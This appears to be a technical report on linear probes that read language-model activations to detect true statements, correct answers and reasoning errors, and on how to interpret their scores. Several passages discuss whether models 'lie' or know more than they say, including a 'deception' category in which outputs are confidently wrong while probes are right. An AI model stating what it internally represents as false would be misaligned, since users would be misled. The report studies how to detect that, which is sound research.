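# Linear probes for truthfulness and reasoning quality in language models, and how to read null results

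## What is a linear probe, and what does its score measure?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that text. Researchers fit the classifier on labeled examples and leave the network unchanged. They have used probes on language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict parts of speech, sentiment and the latitude of cities, among other properties. This report covers probes that predict whether a sentence is true, whether the answer a model has just given is right, or whether the steps that led to it are correct.

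Language models sometimes output falsehoods even when other evidence suggests they could have answered correctly. A classifier applied to a model's internal activations might catch these cases without relying on what the model writes. Some truth probes separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly, while others do no better than chance on new examples. The latter is a null result, meaning the score can't be distinguished from what we would expect if the activations carried no information about the label.

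Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, tentatively traces probing to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave linear classifiers the name "probes" in their work on image-classification networks. They compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once without disturbing what they measure. They fitted a probe after each block of layers in ResNet-50, a network that recognises objects in photographs. The probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, although training directly pushes only the final layer to suit a linear classifier.

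### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "bat" can reflect the word "baseball" a few words before. The feed-forward part (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. Running a text through the whole stack once is called a forward pass.

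A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. If h(ℓ) stands for the vector at one token after layer ℓ, and a rescaling step is left aside, the update is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output of layer ℓ + MLP output of layer ℓ.

The vector after layer 20 is therefore the original token vector plus everything that the attention and feed-forward parts of twenty layers have added. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Below, "activation" means this vector at one layer for one token. No single entry has a privileged meaning because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space together with the matrices that interact with it would not change the model's behavior. A probe therefore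 uses a weighted sum of all the entries rather than a single entry.

### From labelled texts to a score

A probe's target can be the truth of a sentence. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote one true and one false statement for each of several hundred cities, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China." They ran each statement through a model from Meta's LLaMA-2 family and stored one activation per statement. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they used the layer 15 activation at the closing full stop. They chose the full stop because activations at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, with all statements ending in "China" grouped together whether true or false.

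Other studies choose the probe's input differently. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) averages activations over many tokens and joins those from several layers into one long vector. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) fits a separate probe at every layer and keeps the best one.

The result is a table with one row per text: an activation h and a label y, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Logistic regression, the usual probe, looks for a list of weights w and a constant b such that

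p(h) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The term w·h multiplies each entry of the activation by its weight and adds up the products; σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The fit minimises a loss over the n training examples:

L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σ ( y log p(h) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(h)) ) + λ‖w‖².

The first term penalizes confident mistakes. A true statement has a loss of 0.11 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probe gives it 0.01. The second term, the L2 penalty, keeps the weights small. It is the sum of the squared weights times a number λ that the researcher picks. (Software often uses a setting called C instead, where a larger C means a weaker penalty.) The problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

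A difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation at all. Its direction is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones:

w = μ(true) − μ(false).

Marks and Tegmark call it mass-mean probing.

A probe has to be scored on texts that were not used to fit it. An activation has thousands of entries and a dataset may have only a few hundred rows, in which case a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Alain and Bengio warned that probe measurements would then mean nothing. Marks and Tegmark fit on 80% of a dataset and test on the remaining 20%. Cross-validation, the common alternative, splits the data into, for example, five parts and tests each part with a probe fitted on the other four. Texts that belong to the same question should stay together when the data is split, or the probe can score higher because it was fitted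 on other texts from that question.

### Six points by hand

Suppose an activation has only two entries. Truth moves it along the horizontal axis, by +2 for true statements and −2 for false ones. A second feature, perhaps how formal the sentence is, moves it along the diagonal by (−3, −3), (0, 0) or (3, 3). Each of these shifts is equally common for true and false statements.

| Statement | Activation | Difference-of-means score | Score with weights (1, −1) |
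|---|---|---|---|
| A, true | (−1, −3) | −4 | 2 |
| B, true | (2, 0) | 8 | 2 |
| C, true | (5, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| D, false | (−5, −3) | −20 | −2 |
| E, false | (−2, 0) | −8 | −2 |
| F, false | (1, 3) | 4 | −2 |

The true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0), so the difference of means is (4, 0) and each statement's score is four times its first entry. With the threshold at zero, halfway between the two averages, the probe gets B, C, D and E right and A and F wrong. Its accuracy is 4/6, or 0.67.

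AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Three true and three false statements make nine true-false pairs. B and C each score higher than all three false statements, and A scores higher than D and E but lower than F. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89 and means the probe ranks the statements better than its accuracy suggests.

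The weights (1, −1) do even better, with accuracy and AUROC both 1. They subtract the second entry from the first, which cancels the diagonal movement and leaves every true statement at 2 and every false one at −2. Logistic regression without a penalty converges to this direction, because on data that a straight line can separate, it finds the line with the widest margin. A penalty moves the direction away from (1, −1). If the classes are equal in size, a very heavy penalty moves it all the way to the difference of means.

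So the direction that best separates the classes need not be the direction in which truth shifts the activations. Marks and Tegmark use this scenario to explain why the two kinds of probe differ. The two directions differ whenever another feature varies along a direction that overlaps with the truth direction, even if that feature is uncorrelated with truth. In the example, (1, −1) is twice the truth direction (1, 0) minus the formality direction (1, 1), so adding it to an activation to make a statement "more true" would also make the statement less formal.

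The choice therefore depends on the purpose. Marks and Tegmark correct the difference of means for classifying new data of the same kind. They multiply it by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together within each class. They prove that when the two classes form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, logistic regression finds this same corrected direction. For steering, where the experimenter adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, the uncorrected difference has generally worked better. Steering effects are scored on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements as it treats true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, directions fitted on city statements scored 0.77 for difference of means and 0.13 for logistic regression, although the two probes classified about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model the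 gap nearly vanished (0.58 against 0.55), and logistic regression was better at making the model treat true statements as false.

### What counts as chance

The accuracy expected by chance depends on the mix of labels. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, a probe that always predicts success is 80% accurate, even though it can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Its AUROC is 0.5, the chance level, because it gives every answer the same score. This is the main reason to prefer AUROC when the labels are unbalanced. An AUROC of 0 is as informative as an AUROC of 1, because the probe still separates the classes perfectly but with the sign reversed.

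The real floor for a probe's AUROC can be higher than the nominal 0.5. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), an audit of step-by-step answers to medical questions, fitted probes to detect wrong steps, then refitted them after shuffling the labels among the steps of each question. With shuffled labels, the AUROC was still about 0.60. Shuffling within a question preserves its share of wrong steps, and a probe can exploit that share without being able to tell which steps are wrong. The probe fitted to the real labels scored about 0.82, which is less impressive against a floor of 0.60 than against 0.5. The number of examples also affects how far a score must be from its floor for the difference to be meaningful.

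### Which property the label marks

The formulas are the same whatever the label is, so two probes built the same way can measure quite different things. One possible label is whether a statement the researcher supplies is true. Marks and Tegmark limit this label to plain factual claims. They exclude a question followed by the single word "France", which has no truth value in their sense, and cases where a model says Paris is in Egypt because the prompt asked for a wrong answer.

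Answer correctness is whether the model's own answer matches an answer key. The label depends on the model, since the same question can give a positive example for a strong model and a negative one for a weak model. The correctness probe in *Operational Proto-Introspection* maps the features of one answer to the probability that the answer is right. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses a label that is easy to confuse with this one. It marks a multiple-choice option as correct if the model picks it, so it disagrees with the answer key whenever the model picks a wrong option.

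Reasoning quality is an umbrella term. Many models write a reasoning trace, step-by-step text that precedes the final answer, and researchers judge it in several ways:

- Step correctness is whether an individual step contains an error.
- Logical validity is whether the conclusion follows from the premises, true or not. "All fish can fly, trout are fish, so trout can fly" is valid.
- Recoverability is whether an attempt that has gone wrong can still end in the right answer.

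None of these is the same as answer correctness, because two errors in a calculation can cancel out and a flawless derivation can start from a false premise. Labels are also harder to get. An answer can be checked against a key, but someone has to judge each reasoning step, and the judge is often another language model. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, the best AUROC for the original model was 0.71 with one judge's labels on 500 questions and about 0.82 with a different judge's labels on 1,273 questions. The score therefore depends partly on the judge or the question set, not only on the probed model.

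Probes on reasoning traces may also measure something unrelated to quality. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) includes a probe for whether a step adds, subtracts or multiplies. A high score shows that the activations reflect which operation the step uses, but that operation may well be wrong for the problem.

### From the score to the model

A linear probe can find only what a weighted sum of activations can pick out. The case for using one rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that an activation's position along that direction gives the strength of the concept. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version covers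 only some concepts. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, object that this version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the concepts it covers. They want researchers to tie each claim to one model, one location inside it, one feature and one dataset, and to say whether they mean that the feature is linearly decodable or that the model uses it.

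The second demand matters because a high score does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the direction of a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B into thousands of smaller features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's True/False output was most sensitive. Removing 16 features that were on both lists flipped the output on 13% of statements. Removing 16 that were only on the probe's list flipped it on 6%, and removing 16 random features flipped it on 1%. Much of what the probe relied on therefore had only a small effect on the model's output.

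*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found a starker case in models trained on nested brackets. A probe could decode nesting depth, but deleting the directions it found barely changed the models' behaviour. This does not prove that the models do not use depth, because they may hold the same information elsewhere, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note about such deletions in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

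A low score also doesn't show that a network lacks the information. Earlier researchers often assumed it did, and Belinkov quotes several who took low accuracy to mean that a network did not represent the property. Alain and Bengio had already found evidence against this. They probed an untrained network for handwritten digits, with random weights in every layer, and the probes' error fell from 8% in the first layers to 2% in the later ones. Random layers cannot add information about the digit, but they can rearrange what the image contains into a form that suits a linear classifier better. A probe's score therefore depends on how easily a linear classifier can use the information, as well as on whether the information is there.

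A probe can also score poorly because of how its labels are defined. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and others on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to classify whether a square held a black or a white piece were 62% to 75% accurate. When the researchers changed the labels to "mine" for the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The model represented the board relative to the player about to move, so the colour that counted as "mine" changed every turn. A linear probe's fixed weights can't correct for that change, and the low scores with black and white labels could have been mistaken for evidence that the model represented the board only roughly.

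## Can a linear probe tell true statements from false ones?

A linear probe can tell true statements from false ones when they are short and concern well-known facts. Recent studies report AUROCs above 0.95 on such statements, even for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. It is harder to show that these probes respond to truth and not just to how probable a sentence is, or that they reveal anything we couldn't learn by asking the model.

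### The first classifier

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, guessed that a model that predicts text well should carry some sign of whether the sentence it has just processed is true, because a sentence's truth affects what is likely to follow. "The sun orbits the Earth" will probably be followed by an explanation that this is an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by a discussion of the other planets.

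Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they used a table row to write a true sentence ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), then made a false one by replacing the value with one from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, and two annotators checked them.

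Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, which, unlike a linear probe, can draw curved boundaries between the classes. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning which facts about the test topic are true. Averaged over topics, it labeled 71% of sentences correctly from the activations of OPT-6.7b, an early Meta model, and 83% from those of LLaMA-2-7B. Its accuracy on LLaMA-2 ranged from 92% for cities to 69% for chemical elements. They suspect that the training data contain more about cities than about elements, but they did not test this.

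The same kind of network reached only 54% when the researchers gave it sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model. The wording of the sentences therefore carried little information about whether they were true, at least in a form that BERT's vectors preserve. The network also had not simply memorized its training data, since it fitted 86% of the real labels but only 62.5% after the researchers shuffled the labels.

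This was good evidence that activations carry information about truth, but not that a single direction captures it. Levinstein and Herrmann soon pointed out that the classifier also had trouble with sentences containing "not".

### A direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark looked for such a direction using statements so simple that the models had almost certainly learned which were true. Besides the city statements described earlier, they wrote translations ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", which is false) and number comparisons ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). They added negated versions of the city and translation statements, and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". For false city statements, they drew the wrong countries at the same rates as those countries occurred in true ones, so that a probe could not score well just by detecting that a sentence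 ended in "China".

Marks and Tegmark chose where to probe by patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. The prompt contained two labeled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes the statement true. They ran the model on the Toronto version and stored the activation at every token and layer. They then ran it on the Chicago version, swapped in one stored activation at a time, and measured how far the output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

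In LLaMA-2-13B, three groups of activations had a large effect. One was at the name of the city and probably identified it. Another was at the end of the prompt, just before the model output its verdict. The third lay in between, at the last word of the statement and its full stop, where the researchers expected the truth of the whole statement to be represented. They therefore probed layer 15, the last layer of that group. The location is not universal, since in the 70-billion-parameter model the full stop had this role for city statements but not for translations.

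Before fitting a probe, they examined the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, without using labels. When they plotted the activations along the top two directions for the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements formed visibly separate clusters. So truth was one of the largest sources of variation, although they had built the datasets so that little else would vary.

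Next they trained linear probes on one dataset and tested them on others. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly in both bigger models. The comparisons and translations share neither a topic nor a template, so the probes must have used something more general than facts about numbers. Logistic regression, difference of means and an unsupervised linear method transferred about equally well in the bigger models, but difference of means did worse than the other two in the 7B model.

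The representations of number comparisons also changed with model size. In LLaMA-2-7B, they clustered by surface features, such as whether the sentence contained the token "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70B model, they separated along a common direction for both. Marks and Tegmark conclude that larger models represent more abstract features, perhaps including truth. Their evidence came from only three models in one family, but later work on other models found a similar trend.

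### Changing the model's judgment

The steering effects quoted earlier come from an experiment on the Spanish translations. Marks and Tegmark showed the model two labeled translations followed by an unlabeled one, and added the probe direction to the model's activations at the end of the unlabeled statement. They scaled the direction so that adding it would raise the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one.

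All the directions were fitted on topics other than translation. Adding a difference-of-means direction fitted only on "larger than" statements moved LLaMA-2-13B's judgment of false translations 71% of the way to its usual judgment of true ones. Subtracting it from true translations moved the model's judgment 79% of the way towards "FALSE". With a direction fitted on statements about cities and their negations, the figures were 85% and 97%.

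A direction learned from number comparisons changed the model's verdicts on Spanish vocabulary, so the model probably used something common to both. Oddly, adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probe better at classifying translations but cut the steering effect in the 13B model from 71% to 26%. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

### Truth or mere probability?

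Language models learn to predict text, and true sentences are often more probable than false ones. A supposed truth probe might therefore detect only that a sentence ends in an unexpected word.

The raw probability of a sentence is a poor guide to its truth, because long sentences and rare words lower it. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7b assigned "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". Their classifier gave the false sentence a score of 0.03 and the true one 0.90. The classifier therefore can't just be tracking raw sentence probability, but it could still rely on how expected the last word is in its context.

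Negated statements are a better test. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives each statement:

| Statements | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 | −0.89 |

Training probes on cities and negated cities together improved transfer, mostly because the probes got better at negated translations. A probe that tracked probability would gain little from this training, because high probability goes with truth in one half of the data and with falsehood in the other. It would also do well on the affirmative statements but rank many negated ones the wrong way round.

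They also trained probes to detect probability. LLaMA-13B generated 10,000 pieces of text that stated no facts, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, and the probes were trained to tell these endings apart. They were accurate on the affirmative translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide, but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. So the probes trained on factual statements were detecting something other than probability.

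The interventions separate truth from probability less well. Marks and Tegmark ran all of them on affirmative translations, the dataset with the 0.95 correlation. The direction fitted on likely and unlikely text moved LLaMA-2-13B 70% of the way from "FALSE" to "TRUE", compared with 77% for the city direction. In the 70B model, it moved false translations 68% of the way, compared with 58% for the city direction. Repeating the experiment on negated translations would have been a much stricter test.

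None of these controls can separate truth from common belief, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge. Their statements are all uncontroversial, so labeling them by truth or by common belief gives the same labels.

### One direction for many tasks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, asked whether one linear probe could work far beyond simple statements. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, including trivia questions, summaries and story endings. The model read each input with a right or wrong response that the researchers supplied, so the label describes that response rather than one the model generated.

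Their linear probes used the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. They used these outputs instead of the residual stream because the scores were at least three points higher.

A logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA examples but 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then trained probes on 41 datasets and tested them on the same eight, which came from three kinds of task absent from the training data. Average accuracy in LLaMA-2-7B-chat rose to 69% for logistic regression and 70% for difference of means. The variety of datasets mattered much more than their size, since ten examples from each worked about as well as 800. The difference-of-means probe reached 74% in LLaMA-2-13B-chat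 and 77% in Mistral-7B.

These results support a shared truth signal, but a much weaker one than the scores on city statements suggest. Much of the shortfall from 100% reflects how hard the material is for LLaMA-2-7B-chat, since fine-tuning all of its weights for the same task gave only 78%. A probe could also gain something from differences in style, because in some datasets, including the trivia set TriviaQA, GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers while the right ones came from the original dataset.

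*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports evidence that language models have both general truth directions and directions specific to one domain, which would explain why some probes transfer widely and others fail. In its experiments, the domain-specific directions were better at changing the model's behavior. One possible explanation in the paper is that a general direction is a blend of specific ones and is good enough for detection, but only the specific ones affect the output.

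Not every model has a consistent truth direction either. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negations of the same facts. They counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as success, a lenient standard. The probes failed on all six topics in LLaMA-2-7B, succeeded on four in LLaMA-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This fits the trend Marks and Tegmark saw.

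Bao and colleagues used three linear probes and one neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's, and the choice of probe hardly affected the scores in the more capable models. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found neural-network probes weaker than logistic regression and linear support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest margin. These results give little reason to prefer a non-linear classifier for simple statements.

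### Probing compared with asking

If a model can give the right verdict when asked, a probe adds little for anyone who only wants the verdict. In early results, probes appeared far more accurate than asking the model. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7b was at most 52% accurate when asked outright whether a statement was true, and 54% accurate when also shown a few labeled examples. Their classifier reached 71%. OPT-6.7b did poorly partly because it was biased toward the word "true" regardless of the statement, which the researchers had to correct for.

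Gaps like this led some researchers to describe models as lying, or as knowing better than they say. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied where the gaps come from by fitting linear probes to the last layer of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and comparing them with the probabilities the models gave to each answer. GPT-J's probe was more accurate than its output on all three datasets, but the margins varied widely: 62.5% against 61.8% on yes-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), 88.6% against 84.1% on science exam questions (SciQ), and 71.0% against 50.4% on factual claims written by crowdworkers (CREAK).

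They then sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the output each were:

- **Model confabulation:** the output is confidently wrong, and the probe is unsure.
- **"Deception":** the output is confidently wrong, and the probe is confidently right. The quotation marks are the researchers' own, because such a case does not show any intent to mislead.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe and the output do well on different questions, so one is often unsure where the other is right.

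Only CREAK produced a significant number of "deception" cases, and it also produced many cases in which the probe was wrong and the output right. On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. In most disagreements, the probe, the output or both were uncertain.

Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. When a well-calibrated classifier gives answers a 70% probability, about 70% of them are correct. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while its outputs were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ. In many cases, the probes did better because they handled uncertain questions more sensibly, not because they gave more answers that were both confident and correct. The study does not quantify how much of the advantage came from calibration.

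The comparison also favored the probes, because the probes learned from a training set while the models had to answer without examples. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output was 6.9% more accurate than a probe of the original model on SciQ and 4.0% more accurate on CREAK, but 1.7% less accurate on BoolQ. The researchers used a single prompt format for each experiment and thought better prompts probably existed, especially for CREAK.

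A weighted average of the probe and the model's output reached 90.5% on SciQ with GPT-J, higher than either alone, so the output also contained information that the probe missed.

With a newer model, the gap between probing and direct questioning has closed on simple statements. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Azaria and Mitchell's sentences. A linear probe, a neural-network probe and a direct question with six worked examples all reached an AUROC of at least 0.96.

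| Study | Model | Test material | Probe | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | OPT-6.7b | Simple statements, new topic | 71% (non-linear) | 54% |
| Liu, Casper and colleagues | GPT-J | CREAK claims | 71% | 50% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B-chat | Eight datasets, new tasks | 70% | 65% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | LLaMA-2-13B-chat | Same eight datasets | 74% | 73% |
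| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Same eight datasets | 77% | 59% |
| Haller and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Simple statements | AUROC ≥ 0.96 | AUROC ≥ 0.96 |

The rows differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the large gaps all occur in models without chat or instruction training, including Mistral-7B, OPT-6.7b and GPT-J. Their low scores in the last column may reflect how poorly such models respond to questions as much as what their activations contain.

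One recent claim of a large advantage already looks doubtful. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted a difference-of-means direction on fifty questions and used it to score question-answer pairs. It reached an AUROC of 0.693, against 0.578 for the probability the model gave the answer's wording, which is a weaker baseline than asking the model whether the answer is right. The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests that its authors have largely withdrawn the original conclusion.

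### Simple statements in recent models

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and took the activation at the full stop. Before the first layer, that activation is identical for both sentences and the AUROC is exactly 0.5, so any later separation must come from what the model has computed. When he left out the full stop, the last token was the answer word itself, and the AUROC already differed from 0.5 at the input.

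A logistic regression probe of Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-1.5B model reached an AUROC of 0.989 on 45 pairs of true and false statements about common facts. A single direction, along which the paired activations differed most, reached 0.938. Picking the best of 29 layers inflates such scores, so Vicidomini repeated the search for the single direction with the true and false labels swapped at random within pairs. The average AUROC was then 0.588, well below 0.938 even allowing for the small dataset.

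The scores are lower for facts that the model is less likely to know. On 250 pairs from CounterFact, which includes many obscure facts, the probe scored 0.854 and the single direction scored 0.792. Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completed only 32% of a sample of these facts. *DePass* (2025) reports higher figures for several Llama and Qwen models. Logistic regression on their middle and later layers was often more than 90% accurate on held-out examples from CounterFact and TruthfulQA.

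The layer a probe reads also matters. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the truth of factual statements becomes detectable early in the network but separates from other features, such as whether the sentence is negated, only in the middle layers. Even there, the signal depends on familiar wording. Haller and colleagues found that typos and unusual word order lowered the scores of all three of their methods, and lowered the direct question's scores more than the probes'. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) only partly confirmed the earlier findings for statements that models write themselves.

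A model trained to predict text may develop a truth direction because false statements tend to occur near other false statements, so recognizing one helps to predict what comes next. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea, which is close to Azaria and Mitchell's original guess. In a collection of news articles with factuality labels, two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were spread at random.

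They built a one-layer transformer and trained it on sequences of a subject x, an attribute y, a second subject and a second attribute. Either both attributes were correct or both were random, so the first pair gave a clue to the second. Let g(x) be the correct attribute for x, and g⁻¹(y) the subject to which y belongs. After training, the attention part added approximately this vector once it had processed x and y:

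−α₁e(x) + α₂e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁u(g(x)) − β₂u(y).

Here e(·) and u(·) are the model's input and output vectors for a token, and the four coefficients are positive. If the statement is true, then g⁻¹(y) = x and g(x) = y. The first two terms are then multiples of the same vector with opposite signs, as are the last two, so each pair partly cancels. If the statement is false, nothing cancels and the sum is longer.

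A difference in length alone would not help a linear probe, but transformers also rescale their activations, which the earlier residual stream formula left out. In this model, the rescaling gives every vector the same length. The parts of the vector that did not cancel are therefore larger for true statements than for false ones, and a weighted sum can detect the difference. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without the rescaling, no linear probe could separate true statements from false ones in this model at the attribute token. During training, the model memorized the facts before it began to separate the two.

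Real models are far more complicated, and this is only one way a truth direction could arise. In the toy model, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows the subject in the training data. If large models work the same way, the probe would classify a false claim as true when their training text repeats it often enough.

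## Can a probe tell whether the model's own answer is right?

Probes can predict whether a model's answer will be right, sometimes before the model starts writing it, and several studies report AUROCs above 0.9. But most of these scores come from comparing answers to different questions, so a probe can score well by detecting which questions are hard. When researchers compare right and wrong answers to the same question, the scores usually fall, in some cases to chance.

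### From the question alone

In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues stored the activation at the last token of each question, then let the model answer and checked the answer against a key. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B. Their difference-of-means probe, fitted on trivia questions from TriviaQA, reached AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83 on new trivia questions. The same probe reached 0.73 to 0.88 on which country a city is in and 0.78 to 0.86 on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", but only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

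The direction fitted on trivia may score low on GSM8K because a word problem takes several steps, and the model has not yet taken any of them when the probe reads its activation. This explanation is more likely than the researchers' suggestion that factual and arithmetic correctness may lie along different directions, which doesn't fit the good scores on simple sums. The low scores don't show that the activations lack information about success on GSM8K, because they only test the direction fitted on trivia. Directions fitted on each dataset did reasonably well on new questions from the same dataset.

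A logistic regression on a separate OpenAI model's embeddings of the question beat the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models (0.85 against 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B), but it reached only 0.66 to 0.71 on city questions. The activations therefore seem to carry some information about what the particular model knows, and this information transfers better than the cues in the wording. Part of this information may be a tendency to abstain. Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, which the researchers counted as wrong, and those questions had the lowest probe scores of all.

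When a model reasons at length, a linear probe may miss some of the information available at this early point. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicted whether OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B would succeed when set to high reasoning. A linear probe scored 0.64 and a small neural network scored 0.76. With standard decoding, the network did little or no better than the linear probe.

### During the reasoning

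Reasoning models often try several answers before settling on one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) probed these intermediate answers in QwQ-32B and five models fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. They split each trace where a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively" signaled a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the answer from each segment and judged whether it was right. The probe's input was the last layer's activation at the end of each segment.

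Zhang and colleagues tried linear probes and neural networks with one hidden layer, and in many cases they selected the linear probe. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on competition problems from the MATH dataset, 0.80 on the harder AIME contest and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen version exceeded 0.9 on AIME, but that test had only 30 problems. The method worked much less well on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not trained on long reasoning traces.

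On MATH, a probe on the 8B model's activations could predict to some extent whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. The probe was about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a segment, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. About 77% of the model's intermediate answers were right, so even 79% accuracy is barely better than always guessing "right", but the AUROC also rose toward the end.

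The probe was useful for deciding when to stop reasoning. When the 8B model stopped at the first answer that the probe rated more than 85% likely to be correct, it solved 88.2% of MATH problems, compared with 88.6% without early stopping, and generated about 24% fewer tokens. Stopping every trace after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same number of tokens. But a probe that only recognized easy problems could also save tokens by stopping early on those, and the comparison with a fixed cutoff doesn't rule this out.

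### At the end of the reasoning

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, claim that models detect their own reasoning errors while expressing confidence in the result. They had their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, write one solution to each of 100 problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. They then fitted a logistic regression probe to the activation at the last token of each solution, using solutions with wrong final answers as positive examples.

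On 200 other problems, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.956. A score based on how well five sampled solutions agreed reached 0.823, and the model's stated confidence reached 0.674. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model's stated confidence averaged 4.87 for right answers and 4.55 for wrong ones.

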